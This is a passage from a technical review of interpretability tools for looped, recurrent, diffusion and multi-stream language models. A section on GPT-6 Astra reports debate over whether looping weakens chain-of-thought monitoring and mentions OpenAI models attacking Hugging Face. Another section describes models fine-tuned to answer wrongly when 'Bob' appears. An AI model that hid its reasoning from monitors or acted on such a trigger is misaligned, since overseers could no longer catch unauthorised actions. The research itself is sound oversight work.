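
A model can show a looped pattern even if every layer has its own weights. Depth growing reduces the compute needed to train a deep network by starting with a shallow one and repeatedly copying its middle layers. After each copy, the original and the duplicate train separately. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) compared four models with 24 layers each, counting repeats: an ordinary transformer, a grown one, a four-layer block run six times, and a four-layer block run four times with four separate layers before it and four after.

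Attention's contribution to the residual stream rose and fell every four layers in the grown model and both looped models, but not in the ordinary transformer. In the grown model and the looped model with separate outer layers, one layer in each group of four also drew directly on most of the layers before it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar parallel for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The induction heads' patterns recurred across the layers of grown models and across the passes of looped models.

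So layers with separate weights do not necessarily do different jobs. A researcher who probed the grown model without knowing how it was trained would have no reason to group its 24 layers in fours, and could mistake the repeating pattern for a long series of different steps.

Kapl and colleagues see the shared pattern as a sign of iterative refinement, but some of their other results fit this less well. In the late layers of the grown and looped models, the lens's top five tokens overlapped less with the final top five than they did in the ordinary model. Tuned-lens accuracy on a variable-tracking task also kept improving until later layers than in the ordinary model. They take this to mean that the late layers do indispensable work rather than make small corrections. A pattern that repeats every four layers shows that similar operations recur, but those operations may be improving one estimate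 or applying the same kind of step to new material, as a loop that follows a chain of variable assignments would.

Swapping even a single middle layer did much more damage to the loop of four layers than to the other three models. The loop has only four sets of weights for the whole computation, so its layers may have had to specialise more. Giving the loop its own opening and closing layers restored its robustness to swaps.

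The grown model also benefited from extra passes it had never trained for. Repeating a block of four middle layers raised its accuracy on a word-copying task by up to a factor of two. One repetition brought most of the gain, two usually gave the best score, and more than two often hurt accuracy. The ordinary model rarely benefited, which is consistent with the weak results from looping other pretrained models.

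### Moving a probe from one pass to another

If the passes refine one representation, a probe trained on one pass should work on the others. Kirin tested this on a version of Ouro 2.6B trained further with reinforcement learning, in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026).

The transfer test used a probe that compares two finished answers, A and B, to the same question:

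score = w · (h_A − h_B)

A positive score means that the probe prefers A. The candidates covered maths, coding, logic, reasoning and alignment, and picking at random would find one of the best answers in a group 28% of the time. At layer 8, the probe did so 40% of the time on the first pass, 56% on the second and 63% on the third. Kirin then applied each probe, unchanged, to other passes:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Accuracy compared with a probe trained there |
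|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | Pass 4 | 11 to 21 points lower |
| Pass 2 or 3 | Pass 4 | Within 2 points |
| Pass 4 | Pass 1 | 1 point higher at layer 24, 2 lower at layer 16, 5 lower at layer 8 |

The simplest explanation is that all the passes share one direction for answer quality and that the signal is weak on the first pass, so a probe trained there estimates the direction badly. The first row alone suggests that the first pass stores answer quality in a different format, but this is unlikely because the last row shows that the pass-4 probe works about as well on the first pass as the first pass's own probe does. Brain decoders tested across time can show the same asymmetry.

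This is some of the clearest evidence for refinement across passes, at least for this one property. It also shows that a state can keep drifting, as Ouro's does, while one direction within it stays readable. But the first-pass signal may be very weak. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 33% and 42%, above the 28% expected by chance, and Kirin could not find out why. At layer 8, the first-pass probe beat its shuffled control by only six points.

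A second kind of probe predicted whether the model's answer would be correct. It used states from all four passes over the first 48 tokens of the model's written reasoning, in cases where that text did not yet state an answer. On synthetic logic questions it scored 0.758, where 0.5 is chance, while the model's confidence in its own tokens scored 0.515.

Much of that lead may come from recognising hard questions. On 1,164 new questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question, such as the length of the proof, scored 0.681, and the hidden states scored 0.683. Difficulty can't explain everything, because the probe scored a correct answer above an incorrect one to the same question 74% of the time. However, a simple classifier given only the words did so 75% of the time. Both seemed to detect answers the model was about to give too early.

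The probe therefore reveals little that isn't also in the text. Kirin found no sign that the model uses the signal, and pushing the model's states along related directions did not improve its answers. Probes for ranking answers also worked on an ordinary transformer, so such information is readable without looping.

### Whether the loop sees the prompt again

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) applied the same tests to eight looped models. Huginn, Parcae and a retrofitted version of the language model OLMo are what the paper calls re-read loops, because they receive the prompt again on every pass. The other five, LoopUS (a converted Qwen model) and four versions of Ouro, are carry loops, which receive the prompt once and retain it only in their state.

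The toy loop suggests why this should matter. It ends at 8 whether it starts from 0 or 800, because the 4 it adds on every pass determines the outcome. A re-read loop can lose its starting state in this way and still work, but a carry loop would lose the prompt, which is its starting state.

Olszowiec and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the state at the last prompt position just before the loop began:

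| | Carry loops | Re-read loops |
|---|---|---|
| Noise four times the size of the state | Broken text, or fluent text unrelated to the prompt | Little effect |
| Noise fifty times the size of the state | Not tested | Little effect |
| Passes beyond the training number | Ouro's predictions get worse | Not tested |
| Later passes within the trained range | Base Ouro peaks at pass 3 or 4 | Predictions improve or level off |

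At twice the size of the state, Ouro 1.4B still wrote fluently but refused 25% of the safety test's requests instead of 73%. It had misread the request in many of the changed answers.

The comparison can't fully separate the effects of the design from those of the training. The loops that re-read their input were also trained from random starting states and with a varying number of passes, both of which teach a model to ignore its starting state. Blayney and colleagues' tests on untrained networks support the idea that injection itself plays a role.

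If a researcher uses activation patching to replace the state of a re-read loop on an early pass, the output may not change, because later passes pull the state back towards a point set by the prompt. As with self-repair, this wouldn't show that the original state was unimportant. To test that, the researcher would have to repeat the replacement on every later pass or also change the injected input.

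To measure when a model settles on a token, Olszowiec and colleagues recorded the pass after which its top token no longer changed. In six of the eight models, 76% to 89% of answer tokens had settled after the first pass. Huginn was more gradual, with 33% settled after one pass and 90% only after eight to eleven. But most tokens in any text are easy to predict, so an average over all of them is weak evidence about the few on which the reasoning depends. Harder maths problems barely changed the results.

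The base versions of Ouro were trained with four passes. They predicted the prompt's own tokens best on the third or fourth pass and worse on the fifth and sixth. Olszowiec and colleagues conclude that the loop has learned a four-step pipeline rather than a process that keeps improving. The peak doesn't establish this, because four rounds of refinement would also peak there if the fifth pass produced states that the output matrix had never learned to decode.

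Another of their tests gave evidence against the idea that looped layers do different jobs on different passes. In the last layer of the block, no model's attention heads took on new roles from pass to pass. The heads shifted most in Ouro 1.4B, and about half of that shift was common to all of them. This agrees with Blayney and colleagues' finding that each layer keeps its role.

The two groups appear to disagree about whether Ouro settles. Olszowiec and colleagues counted a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first ones. By this standard, 93% to 96% of tokens settled in Ouro 2.6B, but only 10% to 19% in Ouro 1.4B, the version Blayney and colleagues studied. The standard is also looser, since steps of size 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would soon meet it even though their total distance grows without limit.

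Some lenses don't work reliably on looped models. Olszowiec and colleagues cite Wang and Reid (2026), who found that a J-lens fitted to the unrolled Ouro failed at the boundaries between passes. In Huginn, the lens worked for only about two passes.

### GPT-6 Astra

The reports that GPT-6 Astra loops some of its layers don't describe the loop. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticised The Information for causing undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This comes close to confirming the looping, but the statements Kahn quotes from Pachocki don't describe the architecture, and Pachocki promised details later. The looping, the layers involved and the number of passes therefore remain unconfirmed.

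Pachocki has also said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth here means the number of operations that must happen one after another, so it counts virtual layers. If the statement is accurate, a model with as many distinct layers as GPT-4 could run all of them twice, or half of them three times, but not the whole stack four times as Ouro does. Astra may not loop at all, since an ordinary transformer with up to twice as many layers as GPT-4 would also fit the statement.

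Safety researchers objected because developers rely on a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, to catch unauthorised actions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that written reasoning was one of the only ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

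Pachocki accepted that monitoring could become harder, but said the reasons would not depend on changes in architecture. The open models give some support to both sides. Looping doesn't remove written reasoning, since the loop runs inside the computation of each token and a model such as Ouro-Thinking still writes out its steps. Huginn also solved far more maths problems when it could write out its steps. But looping does allow more computation between one written token and the next, and training could teach a larger model to use it for steps it would otherwise have written. Only OpenAI could compare Astra with an otherwise identical model without the loop, which would separate the effect of looping from that of training.

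Anyone reading Astra's hidden states would also need to know whether its loop receives the prompt again. If it does, readings from late passes may mostly repeat earlier ones, and patching an early pass may have no visible effect. If it doesn't, the states may keep drifting, and a probe trained on the first pass may do badly on later ones.

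## Models with recurrence over tokens, repeated denoising or several residual streams

A looped model runs its layers several times, but each run still leaves one hidden state per token position. Some other designs don't have a single state for each position at each stage. Mamba and RWKV keep a memory beside the residual stream, diffusion models rerun the whole network on a changing text, and hyper-connections use several residual streams instead of one. Before probing "the state at layer 8" of such a model, a researcher has to decide what that state includes.

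### A memory beside the residual stream

Mamba is a state-space model, a modern kind of recurrent network without attention. Each of its layers has a memory of fixed size, which it updates at every token:

s_t = A_t·s_(t−1) + B_t·x_t

y_t = C_t·s_t + D_t·x_t

Here x_t is the layer's input at token t, s_t is the layer's memory, and y_t is the readout from which the layer computes its addition to the residual stream. A_t sets how much of the old memory remains, B_t sets what enters the memory, and C_t sets how much of the memory reaches the residual stream at this token. Mamba computes A_t, B_t and C_t from the current input. RWKV has a different update rule but also carries a memory from token to token.

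Both models also have an ordinary residual stream. The Markov property holds if the state includes all positions, because a layer's memory depends only on the inputs it has received so far. The property fails if a researcher records only the current token.

A transformer also uses earlier tokens, but it keeps a separate key and value for each one, computed from that token's hidden state. A lens applied to those hidden states therefore covers much of the same information. Mamba merges the earlier tokens into one memory with its own coordinates, which a lens made for the residual stream can't decode.

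Suppose one layer stores the number 8 when it reads "Needle" and keeps it for the rest of the sentence:

| Token | Memory | C_t | Added to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Needle" | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| "its" | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| "northern" | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| "with" | 8 | 1 | 8 |

In the residual stream, the 8 seems to vanish and then to be worked out again at "with". The memory held it throughout.

The memory can account for much of a layer's output. *Selective State-Space Adaptation and Retrieval for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) ran small Mamba blocks, added to a language model as adapters, with and without their memory. Removing the memory changed the output by 13% of its size at the first sampled position and by just over 60% through the rest of the prompt. The test used only five prompts, and a full Mamba model may rely on its memory to a different degree.

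### Transformer tools on Mamba and RWKV

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) trained tuned lenses on three sizes of Mamba and on a 3-billion-parameter RWKV. As in transformers, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth. These models have the only feature the method requires, a residual stream in which each layer normalises its input and adds its output.

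In Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses mostly decoded the input token. Paulo and colleagues think this happens because Mamba uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to score output tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both, and its lens readings almost never show the input token for long.

Probes transferred as well. The team fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and a similar transformer to answer wrongly whenever the prompt mentioned "Bob". They trained linear probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, which the models answered correctly, and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". Logistic regression recovered the true answer with a score of 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in the transformer, where 0.5 is chance.

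All these lenses and probes read the residual stream. The team changed the model's behaviour by adding a vector to the memory, but left reading predictions from the memory to later work. Editing the memory and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. One possible reason is that an edit to the residual stream already changes the memory.

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used activation patching to find where Mamba 2.8B recalls facts. They ran the model on a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and again with "Pelé" as the subject. They patched single hidden states from the first run into the second and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" came back:

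indirect effect = (p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

Across 400 facts, the effect of patching stood out at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. At the last token of the prompt, patching had almost no effect up to layer 46 of 64 and then restored nearly the full probability.

In a separate experiment, preventing the subject's tokens from passing information to later tokens lowered the probability of the right answer when the block covered the earliest layers, and again around layers 43 to 48. Mamba therefore seems to gather information about the subject first and move it to the end of the prompt later. Because this result comes from interventions, it is good evidence that these two broad steps happen in that order, though only in one model.

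The division between components is less clear in Mamba than in transformers, where patching links the early site to the MLPs and the late site to attention. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the output of Mamba's memory mattered mainly at the late site, but they found no component that had strong effects only at the early site.

They also tested whether a linear map could replace the model's computation from the subject's state to the answer. The map reproduced more than half of the answers for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 of 26 in a transformer of the same size. Mamba's residual stream is therefore about as linear as the transformer's in this respect, but for most kinds of fact the map did not work well in either model.

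Researchers can cut the attention from one chosen token to another in a transformer, but this standard intervention transferred only partly to Mamba. Mamba's layers mix neighbouring tokens through a convolution and a nonlinear function before updating the memory, which makes it hard to remove one token's contribution to what another receives. Sen Sharma and colleagues could only stop a token from influencing all later tokens at once. *LaTIM* (2025) rewrites Mamba's computation so that researchers can estimate how much each token influences each other token, which they can't see directly because Mamba has no attention scores.

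### Reading the memory

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, built a lens for the memory itself by extending the J-lens. For the memory, the average slopes include effects that pass through its later updates. Both lenses translate into the coordinates of the final layer, so the researchers could add their readings after scaling each to length one:

joint reading = J_h·h / |J_h·h| + J_s·s / |J_s·s|

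They tested the lenses on prompts with known intermediate concepts. The score rises with the share of concepts that rank near the top of the vocabulary at some layer, up to a maximum of 1. For Mamba-2, the second version of the model, the results were:

| Task | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens, residual stream | J-lens, memory | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
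| Multilingual | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Arithmetic | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Typos | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
| Associations | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |

Shuffling the memory's coordinates before reading them lowered the memory's score to 0.164 or less on every task. Having more coordinates therefore doesn't explain the memory's lead, except perhaps on poetry, where the shuffled memory still scored 0.049.

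The choice of state also affects the apparent order of steps. On the two-step, multilingual and arithmetic tasks, recovery of the concepts peaked at an earlier layer in the memory than in the residual stream, so a researcher who read only the residual stream would place these concepts at too late a layer.

In one example, Mamba-2 was given the prompt "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border ...". Both lenses found "Seattle" at the end of "Needle". At the tokens of "its northern border", "Seattle" was outside the top 100 at every layer of the residual stream, then returned to first place at the last token. The memory lens ranked it first at layer 28 throughout. This matches the invented example with the number 8. The result doesn't show that the model used "Seattle", since it could have linked the Space Needle directly to the state of Washington.

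The pattern doesn't always hold, either. On a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, the model answered correctly, but "May" appeared late in the residual stream and never reached the memory lens's top 100.

Editing Mamba-2's memory along the lens's directions brought a chosen word into the top five predictions in 258 of 335 trials, and reversing the edits never did. But removing up to ten of the most readable directions from the memory, at every layer in the middle half of the network, changed none of the 37 originally correct answers. Editing the memory can steer the output, but the model didn't need those directions to answer. It may have had the same information elsewhere, as Tiwari and colleagues' truth probe also suggested.

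Wang and Reid edited Mamba-3's memory to change an intermediate concept, and the model gave the matching new answer in 16 of 90 trials. When they edited the residual stream at the same time, no trials succeeded. Reading the two states together can still help.

Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid model from NVIDIA, combines Mamba-2 layers with attention and mixture-of-experts layers, so information from earlier tokens can reach the current one through the Mamba memory or through attention's stored keys and values. Adding a reading of the Mamba memory to the residual J-lens improved results in four of the six tasks. But the residual J-lens was a weak baseline, since it beat the plain logit lens in only one task. Neither lens read the stored keys and values.

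Wang and Reid also inserted a concept into Nemotron and asked the model to name it, supplying the start of an affirmative reply. The model's top prediction was the right word in 93 of 99 trials when the concept went into the memory and in none when it went into the residual stream. So the memory can influence a hybrid's output. But Barez and colleagues say that research on transformers hasn't addressed how recurrent states store information or how to trace causes across their updates.

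### Diffusion models: layers and steps

A diffusion language model writes a whole passage by correcting it repeatedly. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes the masked form, which most open models use. During training, a random process masks some tokens and the network learns to restore them. To generate text, the model starts with every position masked, predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions, and runs again on the partly completed text. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind, does about as well as Llama 3 8B on 15 standard tests.

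A hidden state in such a model needs a layer, a position and a denoising step:

h_(l,k,t)

where k is the step. A 12-layer network that takes 1,000 steps produces 12,000 hidden states at each position.

Within a single denoising step, the network is a transformer in which every position can attend to every other. Each layer has its own weights and adds to a residual stream, so probes and lenses apply as usual. The logit lens shows candidates for the position being read, rather than the next one, because the model predicts the missing word at that position.

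Every denoising step uses the same weights, as in a looped model, but in the plain masked form only the text passes from one step to the next. Suppose the lens shows "Paris" at a masked position in step 5, and the model leaves that position masked. Step 6 starts from the mask and has to work out "Paris" again, with help from any words that step 5 filled in elsewhere. The last hidden state of step 5 therefore affects step 6 only through the text, which a person can read.

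Once the model fills a position with "Paris", the word is part of the input, and a probe will detect it at layer 0 of the next step. Probe accuracy could therefore rise across steps simply because more of the text has been filled in. Training the same probe on the partly completed text alone would show how much information the hidden states add.

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, studied four diffusion models across layers and denoising steps. They applied a logit lens across both to help choose which layers to examine. At those layers, they trained sparse autoencoders on states with different proportions of masked text, because the states change as the masks disappear. They then found features that distinguished, for example, sports from business news, and tracked how active these features were during generation.

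In MDLM, a model with 124 million parameters, the topic features had made half of their total change after 2% of the steps. The sentiment features took 23%. Zhou and colleagues also divided the steps into eighths and measured how much of the growth in each feature fell into each eighth:

| Model | Growth at the deepest layer studied |
|---|---|
| MDLM | Topic: 71% in the first eighth |
| SEDD | Topic: 75% in the first eighth |
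| LLaDA | Sentiment: about 72% in the first eighth; topic and style: 27% to 35% |
| Dream | All features: entirely in the last two eighths |

The order differs between these models. Topic comes before sentiment in MDLM, while in LLaDA sentiment forms mostly at the start. Since the same layers run at every step, the order within a model must come from the changing text (or from a signal indicating the step, if the model receives one), not from different weights being used at different steps.

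The timing seems to matter for behaviour. When Zhou and colleagues concentrated their edits on the steps when a feature was forming, they got a better balance between control and text quality than with equally strong edits at every step. This supports the measured schedule but doesn't show what the network computes at each step. A sport feature, for example, may become active early because the model has settled on sport as its topic, or because the first words to appear were about sport.

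Layers behave differently across diffusion models. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) compared LLaDA with Dream, which began as an ordinary left-to-right model. In LLaDA's early layers, neighbouring tokens had very similar states. Dream resembled Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, both in this measure and in how badly skipping layers hurt its performance. Retrofitted Llama likewise kept the layer profile of the model it came from, so a network's training history may be a better guide to how its layers behave than the way it now generates text.

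### Several residual streams

Hyper-connections replace the residual stream with several parallel ones. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a family of language models, describes a version with four. If x_l is a table with one row per stream, the usual constrained version of the design computes

x_(l+1) = H_res·x_l + H_postᵀ·F_l(H_pre·x_l)

H_pre combines the streams into the single vector that the layer receives. H_post distributes the layer's output among the streams, and H_res mixes the streams with one another. H_res has no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns sums to one.

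The Markov property still holds if "the state at layer l" means all the residual streams together. A probe that reads only one stream can miss information that another carries past the layer.

Adding the streams up is a natural way to get back to one vector, and the constraint on H_res makes this more sensible than it may look. Because the columns sum to one, mixing leaves the total unchanged. If m_l is the sum of the streams and c_l the sum of the entries in H_post, then

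m_(l+1) = m_l + c_l·F_l(H_pre·x_l)

The total is therefore a running sum, like an ordinary residual stream, and a logit lens could read it at any layer. (The original hyper-connections lack the constraint, so mixing alone could change their total.)

But the total doesn't determine what happens next. Take two streams that each hold one number, and a layer that reads only the second stream and adds a copy of what it finds:

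| Streams before | Total before | The layer adds | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 0 and 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

A lens applied to the total gives the same reading in both cases. To see the next layer's input, a researcher would have to read H_pre·x_l instead.

There seems to be no published test of the logit lens or the tuned lens on hyper-connections. The nearest evidence comes from interventions. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most tools for studying language models assume a single residual stream. They trained a model with 781 million parameters and four streams, set two streams to zero at one layer, and then restored one of the two. The score is the share of the damage to the model's predictions that restoring the stream undid, averaged over layers:

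| Streams set to zero | Damage undone by restoring the first | Damage undone by restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% |
| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% |

Either stream repaired more than half of the damage in every pair, so the streams share much of their useful content. But they aren't interchangeable, and how similar two streams looked did not predict how well one could replace the other. The model got only 65 of about 22,000 test facts right, so Peng and colleagues measured changes in its predictions instead of its accuracy.

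Other models may use their extra streams even less. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that after an early phase the streams often hardly mix, and that most of the signal and most interpretable features gather in one of them. A lens on that stream might then work nearly as well as on an ordinary transformer. But this depends on training, since starting the streams differently from one another made one stream less dominant and improved performance. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams for different objectives, which would make any single stream a poor substitute for the rest.

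### Layers that choose among earlier outputs

Attention residuals change the chain between layers more thoroughly. In an ordinary transformer, as *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) explains, layer 30 can't retrieve layer 3's output separately from the rest of the sum. Attention residuals store the earlier outputs one by one and give each layer its own weighted mixture of them. *Depth Memory* (2026) writes the input to layer l as

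a_l = α_(l,0)·v_0 + α_(l,1)·v_1 + … + α_(l,l−1)·v_(l−1)

where v_0 is the word vector and the other v's are the outputs of earlier layers. The weights are positive and sum to one. They depend on a query that the layer learned in training and on the stored outputs themselves, so they vary from token to token.

The Markov property now holds only for the whole list of stored outputs, not for the vector that a layer receives. There is also no single "state after three layers", because later layers can weight the stored outputs differently. If those outputs are 4, 2 and 1, a layer with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 receives 3.5, while one with weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 receives 1.4. Someone plotting the inputs of successive layers could therefore mistake a change in weights for the network revising an estimate.

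A logit lens would have to use some layer's weights. Using the next layer's weights would show what that layer is about to process. To show what the model would output if it stopped early, the lens would need the model's weights for its final output, limited to the outputs stored so far.

A version that uses less memory keeps only the sum of each completed block of layers and a running sum for the current block. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, describes blocks of eight layers, counting attention and mixture-of-experts parts separately, so each block equals four ordinary transformer layers. The outputs within a block again merge into a sum, but later layers can still select among blocks.

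It is uncertain how selective the weights are. *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo and Cai, 2026) reports that they become fairly even in deeper layers, with the largest at around 0.2. If the weights were exactly equal, the mixture would be the ordinary residual sum divided by a constant, which normalisation removes, and the usual lens would apply. However, Luo and Cai attribute the even weights to overlap between the cumulative states that, in their description, the standard design stores. *Depth Memory* describes the standard design as storing each layer's separate output, and a model that does this may have more selective weights.

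Activation patching needs the same care. Replacing the input to layer 8 changes what layer 8 computes, but layer 9 can still read the original outputs of layers 1 to 7 from the store. In an ordinary transformer, the replacement would also reach layer 9 through the residual stream. To test whether later layers depend on layer 3, a researcher should replace layer 3's stored output, so that every layer that reads it gets the replacement.

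## Tests on tasks whose intermediate steps are known

When a lens finds "Seattle" while a model processes a question about the Space Needle, the model may still have answered without using it. Researchers can reduce this doubt by inventing tasks in which each step needs the result of the previous one. They know the correct intermediate results in advance, so they can check a probe's readings against them. A network may still compute the answer another way, and some of the networks below seem to have done so.

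### Permutation traversal

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained small transformers to walk around a circle of 16 numbered nodes. The prompt lists which node follows which, in shuffled order, and then gives a start node and a number of hops. Suppose the list includes

6 → 2, 3 → 11, 2 → 9, 11 → 6

and the question asks for the node four hops from 3. The walk goes from 3 to 11, 6, 2 and 9, so the answer is 9 and the intermediate nodes are 11, 6 and 2. Each prompt uses a new random circle, so the model has to read the list.

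The model trained on walks of 1 to 15 hops and never had to output the intermediate nodes of a walk. But 2 is also the correct answer to the three-hop question from 3, so the model did learn to output such nodes as answers to other questions.

In the paper's notation, a 4 × 8 model runs a block of four layers eight times, for 32 virtual layers in total. These looped models have no input injection, but each pass begins by adding a learned vector that marks the pass number. Sesodia and colleagues trained five copies of each design from different random starting points. A copy counted as successful if it reached 80% accuracy at every walk length.

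| Virtual layers | Design | Successful copies |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Ordinary 32-layer model | 0 of 5 |
| 32 | 16 × 2 | 0 of 5 |
| 32 | 8 × 4 | 5 of 5 |
| 32 | 4 × 8 | 5 of 5 |
| 32 | 2 × 16 | At least 4 of 5 |
| 16 | Ordinary 16-layer model, or 8 × 2 | 0 of 5 each |
| 16 | 4 × 4, or 2 × 8 | 2 of 5 each |
| 8 or fewer | All designs | None |

Depth was necessary but not sufficient, since models with 32 virtual layers ranged from no successes to five. The ordinary 32-layer model also learned the task in four of five copies when Sesodia and colleagues lowered the learning rate (the size of each training step). So it can represent a solution, but training finds one less reliably. Weight sharing may not explain the whole difference, because only the looped models started training with layers that add nothing to the residual stream.

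### Does one pass make one hop?

For every node of the walk and every virtual layer, the team trained a linear probe on the hidden state just before the answer. They counted a node as decodable once the probe's selectivity, measured against shuffled labels, reached 50 points. These are the first layers at which that happened in four-hop walks, for one copy per row:

| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
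|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped 4 × 8 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Ordinary, lower learning rate | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, lower learning rate, another copy | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |
| Ordinary, also trained to predict tokens at layers 8, 16 and 24 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

The looped model's nodes become decodable one after another through the first half of the network, while the ordinary model's become decodable close together near the end. In the third row, the answer became decodable one layer before the node that leads to it, although this copy of the model answered 98% of questions correctly. The copy may have reached the answer another way, or the probe may have missed an earlier encoding of the third node.

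On walks of eight hops, one pass corresponds only roughly to one hop, and only when the model has enough passes. The 2 × 16 model made about one hop per pass in two of the three copies probed, and finished by pass 12. The 4 × 8 model also averaged about one hop per pass, but it took two passes to make the first hop and later made two hops in a single pass. The 8 × 4 model had only four passes and made several hops in each.

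The remaining 2 × 16 copy answered 99% of the eight-hop questions correctly, but hops 2 to 7 never became decodable. Without the other copies, a researcher might have concluded that this design doesn't walk through the nodes at all.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, found a similar dependence on the number of passes in a different task. One version of the task amounts to reading a series of shuffles of four cards and giving the order of the cards after each shuffle. The looped models solved the series from left to right. They solved 1.00 further positions per pass when they had as many passes as shuffles, 2.00 with half as many passes, and 4.00 with a quarter as many. Training thus produced about the slowest speed that would finish the series within the available passes.

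The speed can differ even between inputs to the same model. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained a two-layer block on eight-hop walks with eight passes. Its readings advanced mostly one node per pass on one walk and mostly two nodes per pass on another.

Sesodia and colleagues also applied the logit lens after each pass. In one 4 × 8 copy, the lens gave node 4 a probability of 0.53 after pass 4, and the probability of the matching node rose with each pass, reaching 1.00 for node 7 after pass 7. The lens gave at most 0.10 to nodes that the walk had already left, though probes could still decode those nodes for about two more passes. Information about the old nodes was still fading from the state but no longer affected what the model would write.

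The lens followed the walk this well in only one copy for each number of passes. In the others it showed only the final answer, even where probes found the intermediate nodes. Failing to find steps in a looped model with a logit lens is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

### Replacing the state between passes

To test whether the model uses the staircase, Sesodia and colleagues patched in states from a "donor" question about the same circle. After a chosen pass, they replaced the original states just before the answer and at the answer's first digit with the donor's, then let the remaining passes run. Suppose the original question starts at 3 and has the answer 9, while the donor question starts at 0 and has the answer 7. If those states carry the walk, the model should answer 7.

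It usually did. On six-hop questions, three of the five 4 × 8 copies gave the donor's answer at least 97% of the time once the replacement came after the second pass. A fourth switched completely only when the replacement came after the sixth pass. The fifth, which made many mistakes even without patching, gave the donor's answer 46% to 70% of the time.

The prompt still gives 3 as the start node, but the model answers as if it had started at 0. This shows, as the probes could not, that by then the model takes its answer from the replaced states and no longer from the start node in the prompt. But those states could contain the donor's start node, its current node, or the finished answer in a form that the probes can't read.

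A harder test used a donor with the same start node but a different circle. For example, if the donor's first two hops lead from 3 to 5, and two hops from 5 in the original circle lead to 12, a model that stores only its current node should answer 12. Such mixed answers rose above chance in only one of the five copies, reaching 19% against a chance level of 6%. This may be because the states contain information about the whole circle, or because the other positions processed the original circle in a way that doesn't fit the donor's node. The scoring also assumes one hop per pass, so a model that was a hop ahead or behind would seem to fail.

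Wu and colleagues froze a trained looped model and learned linear maps that change each token's state just before one extra pass. Without a map, the extra pass moved one node further in 48.2% of cases. One map raised this to 99.6%, and a second map made the same pass move two nodes in 98.2% of cases. The maps can't combine information from different positions, so the frozen block must have carried out the moves. The same weights can therefore move one node or two, depending on the state they receive.

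These maps worked less well when used repeatedly. After three uses in a row, the one-hop map led to the right node only 56.3% of the time, so a single controlled pass doesn't show that the model can repeat the step reliably and indefinitely.

For the card-shuffling task, Zhang and colleagues altered the state at one position in one pass, and the resulting errors spread to later positions at the same speed as the solved part had advanced. Decoding and intervention therefore agree more closely on this task than on the permutation walks.

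These tests also showed that an intervention can mislead. Skipping a single pass never changed a correct answer in any of 50 small looped models, although some of these models handled longer inputs far better than others. Skipping had no effect because the models had finished before their last pass. To learn how a looped model solves the problem, a researcher has to intervene before the model reaches its answer.

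### Latent chain of thought

In latent chain of thought, a model doesn't write out its intermediate steps. It feeds its last hidden state back in as the input at the next position. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, give the rule as

h_k = last hidden state of F(prompt, e_1, …, e_k)

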